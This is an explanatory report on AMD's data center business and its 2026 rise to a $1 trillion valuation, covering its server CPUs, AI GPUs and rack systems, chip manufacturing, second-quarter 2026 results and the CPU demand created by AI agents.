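# AMD's data center business and its 2026 climb to a $1 trillion valuation

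## What does AMD sell to data centers?

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a California chip designer, passed $1 trillion in market value on September 21, 2026, the fourth US chipmaker to do so, according to *AMD reaches a $1 trillion market cap as chip stocks drive rally* (Ruberry, 2026). Most of its revenue now comes from data centers, the buildings full of servers where cloud and AI companies run their software. The question is how far that business explains AMD's valuation.

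AMD sells three kinds of chips to data centers: server processors called EPYC, AI chips called Instinct, and networking chips called Pensando. Since 2026 it has also sold Helios, a complete cabinet that combines all three. The company was founded in 1969 and spent most of its history selling processors for personal computers, usually as a smaller rival to Intel. It still sells those, along with the chips inside game consoles.

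### One request, from arrival to answer

When someone asks a chatbot to compare two train fares, the text arrives at a server whose main chip is a central processing unit (CPU). A server CPU has dozens of cores, sometimes more than a hundred, and each core can run a different program. The CPU runs the ordinary software around the AI model. It checks the user's account, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), groups the request with others that arrived at the same moment, and passes the batch to the GPUs.

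A graphics processing unit (GPU), also called an accelerator, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. This suits AI because a model produces an answer by multiplying tokens by its weights, which are billions of numbers, layer after layer. The GPU processes all the question's tokens together, then produces the answer one token at a time and has to read the weights from memory again for each new token.

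The time needed to read the weights from memory often limits how fast a model can generate tokens. If a model has 100 billion one-byte weights and uses all of them for every token, a GPU whose memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, the rate of AMD's MI350 series, takes 12.5 milliseconds to read them once. A single user can therefore receive at most 80 tokens a second. When the GPU serves many users in one batch, they share each read of the weights. Because memory speed limits output, every such chip has stacks of costly high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it.

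The largest AI models do not fit in one GPU's memory. Engineers split the weights over several GPUs, each of which computes part of every layer, and the GPUs must exchange partial results before the next layer can begin. If the links between them are slow, expensive GPUs sit idle while they wait for data. The industry addresses this with rack-scale systems. Each is a full cabinet of GPUs, CPUs and networking that one company designs as a single machine, with links fast enough for the GPUs to work on one model together. Helios, AMD's first rack-scale system, has 72 GPUs per rack in the configuration that AMD (2025) used for comparisons at its November analyst day.

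To compare the fares, the model needs current prices, so it outputs a call to another program, perhaps a timetable search. A CPU runs the search and returns the result to the GPUs as new tokens. This loop may repeat dozens of times before the user gets the final text. The industry calls this agentic AI, and it requires far more CPU work than answering a plain question. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts in November 2026 that cloud providers had added EPYC capacity for such agents, and that AMD had won major deployments of "head nodes", the CPU servers that direct groups of GPUs (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). Su has an obvious interest in this account of demand, but agents do need CPUs to run the programs they call.

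### Training and inference

Answering the question about fares is inference, which means using a finished model whose weights stay fixed. Training happens earlier and sets those weights. The GPUs run a batch of text through the model, measure how far its predictions of each next token differ from the real text, work backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust every weight slightly. They repeat this process across trillions of tokens.

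By a common rule of thumb, inference takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six, because the backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. So once a model in service has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, inference has used as much computation as training did, and a popular model can go on to use more.

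The difference between training and inference matters to AMD because it competes with a stronger rival. A large training run ties thousands of GPUs into one job, and a fault or a slow link in one place can hold up the rest, so a laboratory has good reason to stay with hardware and software it already knows. Inference consists of separate requests, so a buyer can run one model on one rack from a new supplier, measure the cost per token, and then decide whether to order more. AMD sells its GPUs for both purposes, but Microsoft agreed to install Helios racks for inference, as AMD (2026) announced with its second-quarter results.

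### Who makes the chips

AMD designs its processors and pays other companies to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints the circuits of AMD's newest chips onto silicon discs called wafers, and partners in Asia package and test the results, according to AMD's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator. AMD therefore spends more on research and development ($4.9 billion in the first half of 2026) than on property and equipment ($1.2 billion).

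AMD can grow quickly without building factories if it can get enough of TSMC's output. In a filing, AMD warns investors that its manufacturers also work for its competitors and could put those competitors first, or raise prices at short notice. AMD has no long-term commitments from some of these suppliers. In the same filing, it reports an industry-wide shortage of memory, which it also has to buy from others.

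AMD usually builds a large server processor by joining several small pieces of silicon, called dies or chiplets, in one package, mainly because a small die is less likely to contain a defect. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, and a simple model gives the share of dies without any as e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die in square centimeters. If D is 0.1, 45% of dies measuring 8 square centimeters have no defects, compared with 82% of dies measuring 2 square centimeters. The manufacturer tests the small dies before assembly and throws away only the bad ones, so each working processor takes about 10 square centimeters of silicon with four small dies, compared with about 18 with one large die. The real saving is smaller because chipmakers also sell imperfect dies with the faulty cores switched off.

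Standard chip-printing machines cannot expose a die much larger than 8.5 square centimeters, so a larger processor has to be built from several dies. Chiplets also let designers mix manufacturing processes. For the 2019 generation of EPYC, TSMC made the dies with the cores on its newest process, and GlobalFoundries made the central die, which handles memory and connections, on an older, cheaper one. The MI350 GPUs stack eight compute dies on top of two larger base dies, with the HBM alongside.

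A signal between dies, however, takes more time and energy than a signal within one. AMD handles these signals with Infinity Fabric, its own design for the links between dies and between processors. Assembling the dies also becomes a difficult manufacturing step, in which some parts fail and companies wait for capacity.

### From EPYC to whole racks

AMD had more or less left the server market when it launched EPYC on June 20, 2017. CRN's *AMD Takes Aim At Intel's Hold On The Server Market* described the launch as a return after a four-year hiatus. The first models had up to 32 cores, which AMD reached by joining four eight-core dies, and Microsoft's Azure cloud and the Chinese search company Baidu announced that they would install them. In the launch announcement, AMD (2017) listed Intel's dominance among the risks and warned that it could run short of cash if revenue and financing fell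 short. A supply agreement also required AMD, with limited exceptions, to buy all its CPUs from GlobalFoundries, the company that had taken over its factories in 2009. AMD later moved production of its newest dies to TSMC, which gave EPYC access to better manufacturing than Intel then had.

AMD announced its Instinct line of GPUs in December 2016 and shipped the first cards in 2017, but for years its best-known customers were scientific laboratories. Frontier, the American supercomputer that topped the world ranking in 2022, runs on Instinct GPUs and EPYC CPUs. AI companies began buying Instinct GPUs in large numbers only with the MI300 series, which AMD launched in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's chips. AMD has since moved to a new generation every year, with the MI350 series in 2025, the MI450 in 2026 and, if its plans hold, the MI500 in 2027.

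Much of the rest of AMD's data center lineup came from companies it bought. In February 2022 it completed its purchase of Xilinx, paying in shares then worth about $49 billion. Xilinx was the leading maker of field programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after manufacture. Most of that business has little to do with AI data centers. Pensando, which AMD bought in May 2022 for about $1.9 billion, is more relevant to Helios. It makes data processing units (DPUs), which handle network and storage tasks that the CPU would otherwise do. The Pensando brand now also covers the network cards that connect GPUs in different machines.

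The last large piece AMD bought was ZT Systems, which designed and built servers for cloud companies. AMD's *Form 10-K/A* (2026), a corrected version of part of the annual report, gives the terms. In March 2025 AMD paid $3.2 billion in cash and 8.3 million of its own shares. It kept the design engineers and sold the factories in October 2025 to Sanmina, a contract manufacturer, for $2.4 billion in cash and 1.2 million Sanmina shares. AMD could receive up to $450 million more if Sanmina meets certain conditions. In 2026 AMD paid back $243 million as an adjustment to the sale. Excluding shares, AMD spent a net of about $1 billion in cash for a team that can design a whole rack.

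If AMD had kept the factories, it would have competed with the server makers that buy its chips. Instead, Sanmina is its preferred partner for building complex AI systems. AMD remains a design company, but it now designs cabinet-sized systems.

### What counts as Data Center revenue

AMD reports its finances in three segments. The segment descriptions below follow the definitions in its quarterly results, and the revenue figures come from its annual report.

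| Segment | Main contents | Revenue in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | AI accelerators, server CPUs, GPUs, APUs, DPUs, AI network cards, FPGAs and adaptive SoCs for data centers | $16.6 billion | up 32% |
| Client and Gaming | CPUs, APUs and chipsets for desktops and notebooks; separate graphics chips; semi-custom chips and development services | $14.6 billion | up 51% |
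| Embedded | CPUs, APUs, FPGAs, system modules and adaptive SoCs for embedded uses | $3.5 billion | down 3% |

An APU combines a CPU and a GPU in one product. An adaptive SoC (system-on-chip) combines FPGA circuitry with ordinary processor cores. AMD designs each semi-custom chip with one customer for that customer's product, such as Sony's PlayStation 5. The Embedded segment sells chips for cars, aircraft, factory machines and medical equipment, and it includes most of the business AMD acquired with Xilinx.

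AMD reports a single revenue figure for its Data Center segment, combining EPYC CPUs and Instinct GPUs, which makes it harder to value AMD as an AI company. The two product lines face different competitors (chiefly Intel in CPUs and Nvidia in GPUs) and earn different margins, but the split between them is available only from executives' remarks and analysts' estimates. The segment's reported profit also does not deduct the cost of employees' stock awards or certain costs of past acquisitions, which AMD records in a separate category called "All Other".

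AMD tells investors that hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, buy a substantial portion of its data center products, either directly or through the manufacturers that build their servers. AMD usually sells through individual purchase orders with no minimum quantity, and customers can generally cancel an order for standard products more than 30 days before shipment without a significant fee. The multiyear agreements it has signed with AI companies since October 2025 depart from this practice.

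### Market value, margins and two versions of profit

Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. AMD traded at $613.31 during the day on September 21, according to KSL's *AMD joins $1 trillion club as chipmakers rally on AI-driven demand*, a Reuters report. AMD had an average of 1,632 million shares outstanding in the second quarter, which gives a market value of just over $1 trillion. In late June 2025, the shares had closed at $143.81, and AMD had almost as many outstanding. Almost all of the increase in market value therefore came from the share price, which reflects what investors expect AMD to earn in future years, and the increase is not money that AMD has received.

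Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products. For AMD, that cost is mostly what it pays TSMC, packaging companies and memory makers. Its gross margin was 50% in 2025, and would have been a little over one percentage point higher without $440 million of net charges on the MI308, a GPU for China that US export controls blocked for part of the year. Revenue can grow without gross margin rising, because a rack full of memory and other parts bought from suppliers can bring in a lot of revenue at a lower margin than a CPU.

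AMD reports its profit in two ways. One follows generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the rules that US companies must use. The other, "non-GAAP", leaves out items that management considers unrepresentative of the business. For the fourth quarter of 2025, AMD (2026) reported net income of $1.5 billion under GAAP and $2.5 billion without the excluded items.

Most of the gap between AMD's GAAP and non-GAAP profit comes from excluding two expenses: amortization of acquired assets and stock awards to employees. When AMD buys a company, it records the acquired technology and customer relationships as assets and charges their cost against profit over many years. These charges use no cash, and most come from the Xilinx acquisition, so there is a fair case for excluding them when judging current business. The case for excluding stock awards is weaker, because AMD grants them every year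 and each new share reduces the portion of the company that existing shareholders own. Adjustments can also lower non-GAAP profit, as in the second quarter of 2026, when AMD excluded $483 million of gains on its investments.

The choice between GAAP and non-GAAP figures hardly affects gross margin, which was 54% under GAAP in that quarter and 56% non-GAAP. It has more effect on earnings per share, which were $1.38 under GAAP and $1.66 non-GAAP. Analysts' forecasts for AMD normally use non-GAAP earnings, so a price-to-earnings ratio based on those forecasts makes the shares look cheaper than one based on GAAP earnings would.

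## What do the second-quarter 2026 results show?

AMD's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, the three months to June 27, was $11.5 billion, up 50% from a year earlier. The Data Center segment accounted for $3.48 billion of the $3.85 billion increase, or about 90%. The table shows the results AMD published on August 4, in millions of dollars. AMD reports one combined profit figure for Client and Gaming.

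| | Revenue, Q2 2026 | Revenue, Q2 2025 | Change | Operating income, Q2 2026 | Operating income, Q2 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | 6,718 | 3,240 | +3,478 (107%) | 2,103 | −155 |
| Client and Gaming | 3,841 | 3,621 | +220 (6%) | 582 | 767 |
| – of which Client | 3,062 | 2,499 | +563 (23%) | | |
| – of which Gaming | 779 | 1,122 | −343 (−31%) | | |
| Embedded | 977 | 824 | +153 (19%) | 386 | 275 |
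| All Other | | | | −1,081 | −1,021 |
| Total | 11,536 | 7,685 | +3,851 (50%) | 1,990 | −134 |

The 90% figure is so high partly because gaming revenue fell, offsetting some of the growth elsewhere. Among the businesses that grew, Data Center accounted for 83% of the added revenue and PC processors for 13%. AMD attributed the gaming decline to lower sales of semi-custom chips, most of which go into game consoles.

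The second-quarter results were only slightly better than analysts had expected. In May, AMD (2026) forecast revenue of $10.9 billion to $11.5 billion, and actual revenue was just above the top of that range. Data Center revenue was 1.2% above the consensus forecast, according to S&P Global (2026).

### From a loss to a 31% margin

Data Center had operating income of $2,103 million, or 31% of its revenue, compared with a loss of $155 million a year earlier. That $2,258 million improvement was larger than the whole company's because Client and Gaming earned less than it had a year earlier. Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, linked Client and Gaming's lower profit to spending on sales efforts and new products, according to the earnings call transcript in StatementDog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

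About $800 million of the improvement in Data Center operating income reflects charges that lowered the 2025 result, rather than better performance in 2026. AMD (2025) recorded those charges on the MI308, its GPU for China. Without them, the segment would have earned about $645 million in the 2025 quarter, or 20% of its revenue. On that basis, operating income a little more than tripled, and AMD kept about 42 cents of each added dollar of Data Center revenue as operating profit.

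AMD does not publish a gross margin for the segment, but the company-wide figures give some idea of why profit grew faster than sales. Non-GAAP operating margin was 27%, up from 22% a year earlier without the MI308 charges. Roughly half of that gain came from a higher gross margin, which rose from 54% to 56% on the same basis. The rest came from operating expenses growing more slowly than revenue, at 40% compared with 50%. Designing a chip costs about the same however many AMD sells, so a chip company's margin tends to widen when volumes rise quickly.

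The charges distort earnings per share even more. Non-GAAP earnings rose 246%, from $0.48 a share to $1.66. On the call, Hu cited growth of about 82%, which excludes the charges from the 2025 figure. GAAP net income rose 163% to $2.3 billion, but a tax benefit in 2025 makes that comparison unreliable. AMD made an operating loss in the 2025 quarter and reported a net profit of $872 million mainly because it released $853 million of tax reserves.

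Cash flow was less impressive than profit. Free cash flow (cash from operations minus purchases of property and equipment) was $1.6 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier but down from $2.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026. AMD spent $808 million on property and equipment, more than twice as much as in the previous quarter. During the quarter, the amount customers owed AMD rose by $1.2 billion and inventories grew by $0.4 billion. AMD's unpaid bills to suppliers grew by $2.3 billion, nearly as much as the $2.4 billion of cash its operations generated. This is not alarming for a company building up stock ahead of a product launch, but AMD will have to pay those bills, so the quarter's cash flow looks somewhat better than it would have if AMD had paid at its usual pace.

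### How much of the 107% comes from the MI308?

AMD designed the MI308 for Chinese customers to comply with earlier US limits on chip exports. In April 2025 the US government began to require a license for it, which left AMD with chips and supply orders it could not use. AMD lost sales in the second quarter of 2025, which reduced its revenue. It also wrote down the value of its inventory, which added about $800 million to its costs. The write-down did not change revenue, so only the lost sales affect the 107% growth rate.

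AMD estimated those lost sales at $700 million when it gave its forecast for the quarter in May 2025, according to Counterpoint Research. GuruFocus' *Q1 2025 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) assigns that figure to the Data Center segment. For all of 2025, AMD expected to lose $1.5 billion in sales, which Hu attributed to the April controls, RTÉ reported.

With $700 million added back to the 2025 quarter, Data Center revenue would have grown about 71%, from $3,940 million to $6,718 million. The same adjustment cuts AMD's total revenue growth from 50% to 38%. Data Center still accounts for 88% of the increase, nearly the same share as without the adjustment.

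The $700 million is a forecast from early in the quarter, and the actual loss may have been different. The adjusted growth rate would be 80% with a loss of $500 million and 62% with a loss of $900 million. The estimate is at least plausible, because Data Center revenue fell by $434 million between the first and second quarters of 2025 even though AMD's server CPU sales reached a record, so GPU sales must have dropped sharply.

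The 107% growth rate is close to the growth of everything AMD sells to data centers other than the MI308, because that chip was largely missing from the 2025 quarter and probably made up little of the 2026 one. An investor who assumes that China will stay mostly closed has some reason to prefer this rate to the 71%. The 71% rate compares the 2026 quarter with what the 2025 quarter would have been if the Chinese market had been open.

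The 2025 quarter was a low starting point even outside China. In slides from May 2025, AMD (2025) expected to step up MI350 series production only by the middle of that year, so the quarter came at the end of an older generation of GPUs. Comparing over two years avoids both problems. Data Center revenue was $2,834 million in the second quarter of 2024 and has since grown by an average of 54% a year, which is still very fast for a business of this size but half the headline rate.

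MI308 sales to China have resumed on a small scale. AMD (2025) reported none for the third quarter of 2025. In November 2025, Su said AMD had received some licenses but was still assessing Chinese demand, TrendForce reported. AMD sold about $390 million of the chips in the fourth quarter and forecast about $100 million for the first quarter of 2026. Its outlooks for the second and third quarters of 2026 include no MI308 figure. Each $100 million of MI308 sales in the second quarter of 2026 would account for about three percentage points of the 107% growth.

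Licensing does not seem to be the only obstacle to AMD's chip sales in China. In November 2026, a US House committee released records showing that the US export-control agency had licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped" and do not confirm any deliveries. AMD has been putting more effort into other business in China, including AI PCs, local software developers and university partnerships, according to DIGITIMES's *AMD pivots to China developer ecosystems as Nvidia retreats* (2026).

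### CPUs against GPUs

AMD gave growth rates for its two main data center products but no dollar amounts. On the August call, Hu said EPYC sales had grown more than 70% from a year earlier and Instinct sales had more than doubled. Since the segment's total revenue is public, we can use these rates to narrow down the dollar sales of each product.

Let C be CPU revenue in the second quarter of 2025, in millions of dollars. Everything else in the segment then came to 3,240 − C. If CPU revenue grew by exactly 70%, it reached 1.7 × C in 2026, and everything else made up the rest of the $6,718 million. The growth multiple for everything else is therefore

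(6,718 − 1.7 × C) ÷ (3,240 − C).

The table works this out for several starting values, in billions of dollars.

| CPU revenue, Q2 2025 | CPU revenue, Q2 2026 | Everything else, Q2 2025 | Everything else, Q2 2026 | Growth multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.40 | 1.24 | 3.32 | 2.7 |
| 2.2 | 3.74 | 1.04 | 2.98 | 2.9 |
| 2.4 | 4.08 | 0.84 | 2.64 | 3.1 |
| 2.6 | 4.42 | 0.64 | 2.30 | 3.6 |

If CPUs brought in $2.4 billion a year earlier, the rest of data center revenue roughly tripled. Hu said CPU revenue grew "more than 70%", but even if it grew 80% from the same starting value, the rest still grew to 2.9 times its earlier level. Most of the rest is Instinct, along with networking chips, FPGAs and a few smaller products.

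S&P Global estimates AMD's data center GPU revenue at $2.8 billion, up 209.4%, which implies about $0.9 billion a year earlier. On that estimate, GPUs rose from 28% of the segment's revenue to 42%, and revenue from the remaining products grew 68%, from about $2.3 billion to $3.9 billion. That growth is slightly below the rate Hu gave for EPYC, perhaps because networking chips and FPGAs grew more slowly than CPUs or because the GPU estimate is a little too high. The estimate still fits well with the algebra.

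CPUs were therefore still the larger business in the quarter. Barclays analyst Tom O'Malley asked on the call when GPU revenue would overtake CPU revenue and whether this would happen in 2026. Su said that both would grow a lot and that the market for AI chips was larger, but she gave no date.

By S&P Global's figures, GPUs supplied about $1.9 billion of the segment's $3.5 billion increase, and the other products about $1.6 billion. Adding the $700 million in missing MI308 sales, all of them GPU sales, to the 2025 figure lowers GPU revenue growth to about 74%, barely faster than CPU revenue growth, and raises the other products' share of the increase to 57%. These percentages are imprecise because they combine an outside estimate with a company forecast. Still, both calculations suggest that AI accelerators did not drive the growth alone, and that server CPUs, whose sales AMD links partly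 to AI agents, contributed roughly half of it.

Su also said that the number of CPUs sold and their average price both rose by double-digit percentages, and that the number rose more. If CPU revenue grew 70%, the two growth factors must multiply to 1.7, so the average price rose by between 10% and about 30%, and the number of chips by between about 30% and 55%. Most of the growth therefore came from selling more processors, and the rest came from higher prices, partly because customers chose chips with more cores.

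The GPU revenue came from the MI350 series. AMD had not shipped any Helios racks by the end of the quarter and expected to begin later in the third quarter. The results therefore don't show how well Helios sells or how much it costs to make.

Hu told analysts that server CPUs raise AMD's overall gross margin, while AI products have a gross margin slightly below the company average. The overall margin rose in the second quarter even though GPUs were probably a larger share of sales than a year earlier.

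### Data Center revenue over six quarters

The quarterly figures are a useful check on any comparison between just two quarters. Revenue and operating income are in millions of dollars.

| Quarter | Revenue | Change from a year earlier | Change from previous quarter | Operating income | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 3,674 | +57% | −5% | 932 | 25% |
| Q2 2025 | 3,240 | +14% | −12% | −155 | −5% |
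| Q3 2025 | 4,341 | +22% | +34% | 1,074 | 25% |
| Q4 2025 | 5,380 | +39% | +24% | 1,752 | 33% |
| Q1 2026 | 5,775 | +57% | +7% | 1,599 | 28% |
| Q2 2026 | 6,718 | +107% | +16% | 2,103 | 31% |

The steepest rise came in the third quarter of 2025, when AMD had no MI308 revenue from China. AMD attributed the rise to demand for its fifth-generation EPYC processors and new MI350 GPUs. The segment's revenue that quarter exceeded the $3.9 billion it would have reached in the second quarter with its Chinese sales intact.

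MI308 sales to China partly explain the apparent slowdown in early 2026. Without the $390 million of those sales in the fourth quarter of 2025 and the $100 million that AMD had forecast for the first quarter of 2026, growth between those quarters was about 14% instead of 7%. It then rose to about 17% or 18% in the second quarter, assuming that AMD sold no more than $100 million of the chips. The year-on-year rates also point to faster growth, rising from 57% in the first quarter to the adjusted 71% in the second. The first-quarter rate needs no adjustment for lost sales because the export restriction began only in April 2025.

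The segment's margin was highest in the fourth quarter of 2025, at 33% of revenue, because of gains from the MI308. AMD sold chips it had already written down and reversed about $360 million of the earlier charges. Together, the reversal and the sales to China added $430 million to gross profit, without which the margin was about 26%. Excluding that gain and the $800 million charge in the second quarter of 2025, the margin rose every quarter, from 20% in the second quarter of 2025 to 25%, 26%, 28% and then 31%.

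## Why did demand for AMD's server processors rise so fast?

Server CPUs supplied roughly half of AMD's data center growth in the second quarter of 2026, and their sales then grew faster. Kovar reported that third-quarter sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled from a year earlier. AI agents account for part of this growth. AMD also won business from Intel, and its average prices rose while chips were scarce.

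### Three kinds of server CPU work

On a May earnings call, Su divided the market into three categories (AMD, 2026). General-purpose servers run databases, websites and company software, and Su expected this category to grow at a low double-digit rate. Head nodes, also called host nodes, direct GPUs and need fast cores, because a slow CPU leaves much more expensive GPUs idle. The third category is servers where AI agents run code and use tools. These need many cores because each agent usually works in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where a mistake cannot damage anything else.

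Agents are the smallest of the three categories today, but Su expects them to be the largest by 2030, according to the August call transcript from StatementDog. Su said in May that a typical AI system used to have one CPU for every four or eight GPUs. She saw the ratio moving toward one to one, and possibly to more CPUs than GPUs. AMD's own Helios rack still has one CPU for every four GPUs, so to reach one to one, most of the additional CPUs would have to be in separate CPU servers.

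AMD also earns revenue from head nodes in AI systems that do not use its GPUs. Su told analysts in November that OpenAI had chosen fifth-generation EPYC processors, known as Turin, as the host CPUs for its first custom accelerators.

### A coding agent at work

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges the wrong sales tax and fix it. The table shows the task from start to finish.

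| Step | Chip | Kind of CPU work |
|---|---|---|
| Check the programmer's account and fetch the shop's code from storage | CPU | General-purpose |
| Start a sandbox and copy the code into it | CPU | Agent |
| Turn the request into tokens and send them to the GPUs in a batch | CPU | Head node |
| Read the request and produce a command to run the shop's tests | GPU | |
| Run the tests and collect the error messages | CPU | Agent |
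| Read the errors and write a change to the code | GPU | |
| Apply the change, rebuild the program and run the tests again | CPU | Agent |
| Save the finished change and record the usage for billing | CPU | General-purpose |

The middle steps repeat until the tests pass. Suppose the agent needs 30 rounds, and in each round the model takes 10 seconds to respond and the tests take 20 seconds on four CPU threads. (A thread is one stream of instructions, and an EPYC core can run two at once.) The tests then keep four threads busy for 10 minutes. If 10,000 programmers run such agents at the same time, about two-thirds of the agents will be testing at any moment. They will need about 27,000 threads, or 52 of AMD's largest processors. Ordinary chats with the same model would need almost none of this CPU capacity.

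These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the task. An agent that looks up a train time uses a CPU for a fraction of a second, while one that rebuilds a large program can occupy dozens of cores for minutes. That makes it hard for anyone, including AMD, to predict how many CPUs a given number of agents will need.

### How much of the growth came at Intel's expense?

AMD and Intel both make processors that use the x86 instruction set, so their chips can run the same programs. Mercury Research, a firm that tracks processor shipments, estimates each company's share of the market. The table combines Mercury's figures as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* (2026), HotHardware's *AMD EPYC Server Revenue Share Hits Record 46.2%*, Martin's *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (2026), and Lilly's *AMD Snatches More Server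 CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (2026).

| Quarter | AMD's share of server CPUs shipped | Share counting only EPYC and comparable Intel chips | AMD's share of server CPU revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 27.2% | | 39.5% |
| Q2 2025 | 27.2% | 37.2% | |
| Q4 2025 | 28.8% | | |
| Q1 2026 | 33.2% | 43.5% | 46.2% |
| Q2 2026 | 34.5% | 46.4% | |
| Q3 2026 | 35.5% | | |

The first two columns differ because Intel's data center figures include processors for networking and storage equipment, while AMD counts similar chips as embedded products. *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip Lead* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Mercury's president, Dean McCarron, gave the 46.4% figure for a comparison of EPYC with Intel's main server line, Xeon SP.

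The choice of count also affects price comparisons. In the first quarter of 2026, AMD had a third of shipments but 46% of revenue, which suggests that its average server chip cost about 70% more than Intel's. Tom's Hardware attributed the gap to AMD's higher prices and its popular high-core-count models. On the narrower count, AMD had 43.5% of shipments, which implies a price difference of 12% or somewhat more.

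Market share gains from Intel account for roughly half of the growth in AMD's server CPU revenue. According to Mercury, total server CPU shipments rose nearly 20% in the year to the second quarter, while AMD's share went from 27.2% to 34.5%. AMD's own shipments therefore grew by about 52% (1.2 × 34.5 ÷ 27.2 = 1.52). EPYC revenue grew a little more than 70%, which implies that the average price rose by about 12%. This fits Su's remark that shipments and average price both increased by double digits, with shipments increasing more. If AMD's share had stayed the same, the same price increase would have produced revenue growth of about 34%.

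AI agents explain only part of the rise in demand. Cloud sales and enterprise sales, which go to customers such as banks, manufacturers and telecom companies, both grew more than 70% in the second quarter. Cloud companies run most of the large agent services, so if agents were the main cause, cloud sales should have grown much faster than enterprise sales.

Prices seem to have mattered more in the third quarter. Total server CPU shipments again grew 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*. AMD's share a year earlier was probably between 27.2% and 28.8%, its shares in the neighboring quarters, which would mean its shipments rose by 48% to 57%. Revenue more than doubled, which implies that the average price rose by at least 28%. Part of that increase reflects chips with more cores. In May, Su said that AMD was passing some of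 its higher costs on to customers but that most of the growth would come from selling more chips.

### Why supply ran short

Su told analysts in August that server CPUs had been in short supply throughout the first half of 2026 because AMD had not forecast much of the demand. In November 2025, AMD still expected the market to grow about 18% a year. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to make and then has to be packaged and tested, so AMD had to order much of its spring supply before it knew how strong demand would be.

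Besides wafers, AMD needed more packaging capacity and more substrates, the small boards that connect a processor's dies to the rest of the server. Customers also needed memory to use the processors, and it was scarce and expensive. AMD added to its supply by continuing to sell large numbers of its older Genoa processors. TSMC makes those on an earlier process than Turin, so the two generations compete less for the same production lines.

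Chiplets reduce the number of wafers AMD needs from the newest production lines, because only the dies with the cores have to be made there. For example, a processor might have 8 square centimeters of core dies and 6 of other silicon. A standard wafer has an area of about 707 square centimeters, so without defects or waste at the edges, one wafer from the newest lines would provide the core dies for 88 processors. If all the silicon came from those lines, one wafer would be enough for only 50. For a million processors, AMD would need about 11,000 of these wafers instead of 20,000.

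Su made this argument when an analyst asked whether AMD could increase production on a new process quickly enough. Chiplets are an advantage here, but they don't relieve a shortage of substrates or packaging.

### Venice and Helion

AMD launched the sixth generation of EPYC, called Venice, on July 23, 2026. It uses a 2-nanometer process, a name for a manufacturing generation rather than a measured size. The largest model has 256 cores and 512 threads, compared with 192 cores and 384 threads in the previous generation, Turin, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). The family has more than 30 models, some with fewer, faster cores for head nodes and others with as many cores as possible for agents.

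Venice contributed little to the growth described so far. AMD recorded its first revenue from the chip in the third quarter, and cloud companies plan to start renting out Venice servers in early 2027. Su called early demand for Venice the strongest for any EPYC generation. Server makers have committed to more than 240 designs, 20% more than for Turin.

Su also said that Venice delivers more than twice the performance per watt of the leading x86 processors and up to 3.3 times that of the leading Arm-based ones, according to GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than doubled year-over-year*. Arm is a rival instruction set that the British company Arm licenses to other chip designers. AMD also claims that Venice can run the most agents per watt, but the footnotes to the launch announcement show that AMD estimated this from thread counts and did not run any agents.

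Venice has 512 threads at 400 watts, or 1.28 threads per watt. Nvidia's Vera, an Arm-based server CPU with 88 cores, has 176 threads at 450 watts, or 0.39 threads per watt. Venice's figure is 3.3 times Vera's, the same ratio as in Su's claim about Arm chips, so that claim may also rest on thread counts. But thread counts are a poor measure of speed because two threads on one core share its circuits, and a core in one design can be much faster than a core in another. AMD also used a new measure of power for Venice but the older "thermal design power" for its rivals.

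Venice's advantage over Turin, AMD's previous generation, is smaller when AMD compares whole racks instead of individual processors. At 100 kilowatts per rack, Venice provides 2.08 times as many cores as Vera, and Turin provides 1.86 times as many. Venice therefore fits only 12% more cores than Turin into the same power budget, although the processor alone has 67% more threads per watt. Each Venice core may also be faster, which the rack comparison doesn't measure.

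Helion is AMD's reference design for a CPU-only rack. It holds up to 144 Venice processors with nearly 74,000 threads, enough for about 18,000 sandboxes of four threads each. Su said every major server maker plans to sell a version, with the first due in the fourth quarter of 2026. If customers did want as many CPUs as GPUs, they would need three full Helion racks for every eight Helios racks.

### From $60 billion to $220 billion

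Within nine months, AMD twice raised its forecast for the 2030 server CPU market. Discounting each forecast over five years at its growth rate gives the 2025 market size it implies.

| Date of forecast | Expected growth per year | Market in 2030 | Implied market in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 18% | about $60 billion | $26 billion |
| May 2026 | more than 35% | more than $120 billion | $27 billion |
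| July 2026 | more than 50% | about $220 billion | $29 billion |

Nearly all of the increase in AMD's forecast comes from faster expected growth, since the starting point hardly changed. Su said in May that AMD had asked customers for longer-term forecasts and analyzed how much CPU work their AI systems would need. Both methods are reasonable, but customers' plans can change as quickly as AMD's forecast did.

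Most of the $220 billion would have to come from uses that are still small. Even if general-purpose servers had made up the entire market in 2025, sales for them would reach only about $50 billion by 2030 at 12% annual growth. Head nodes and agents would have to account for the other $170 billion, about six times the whole market in 2025.

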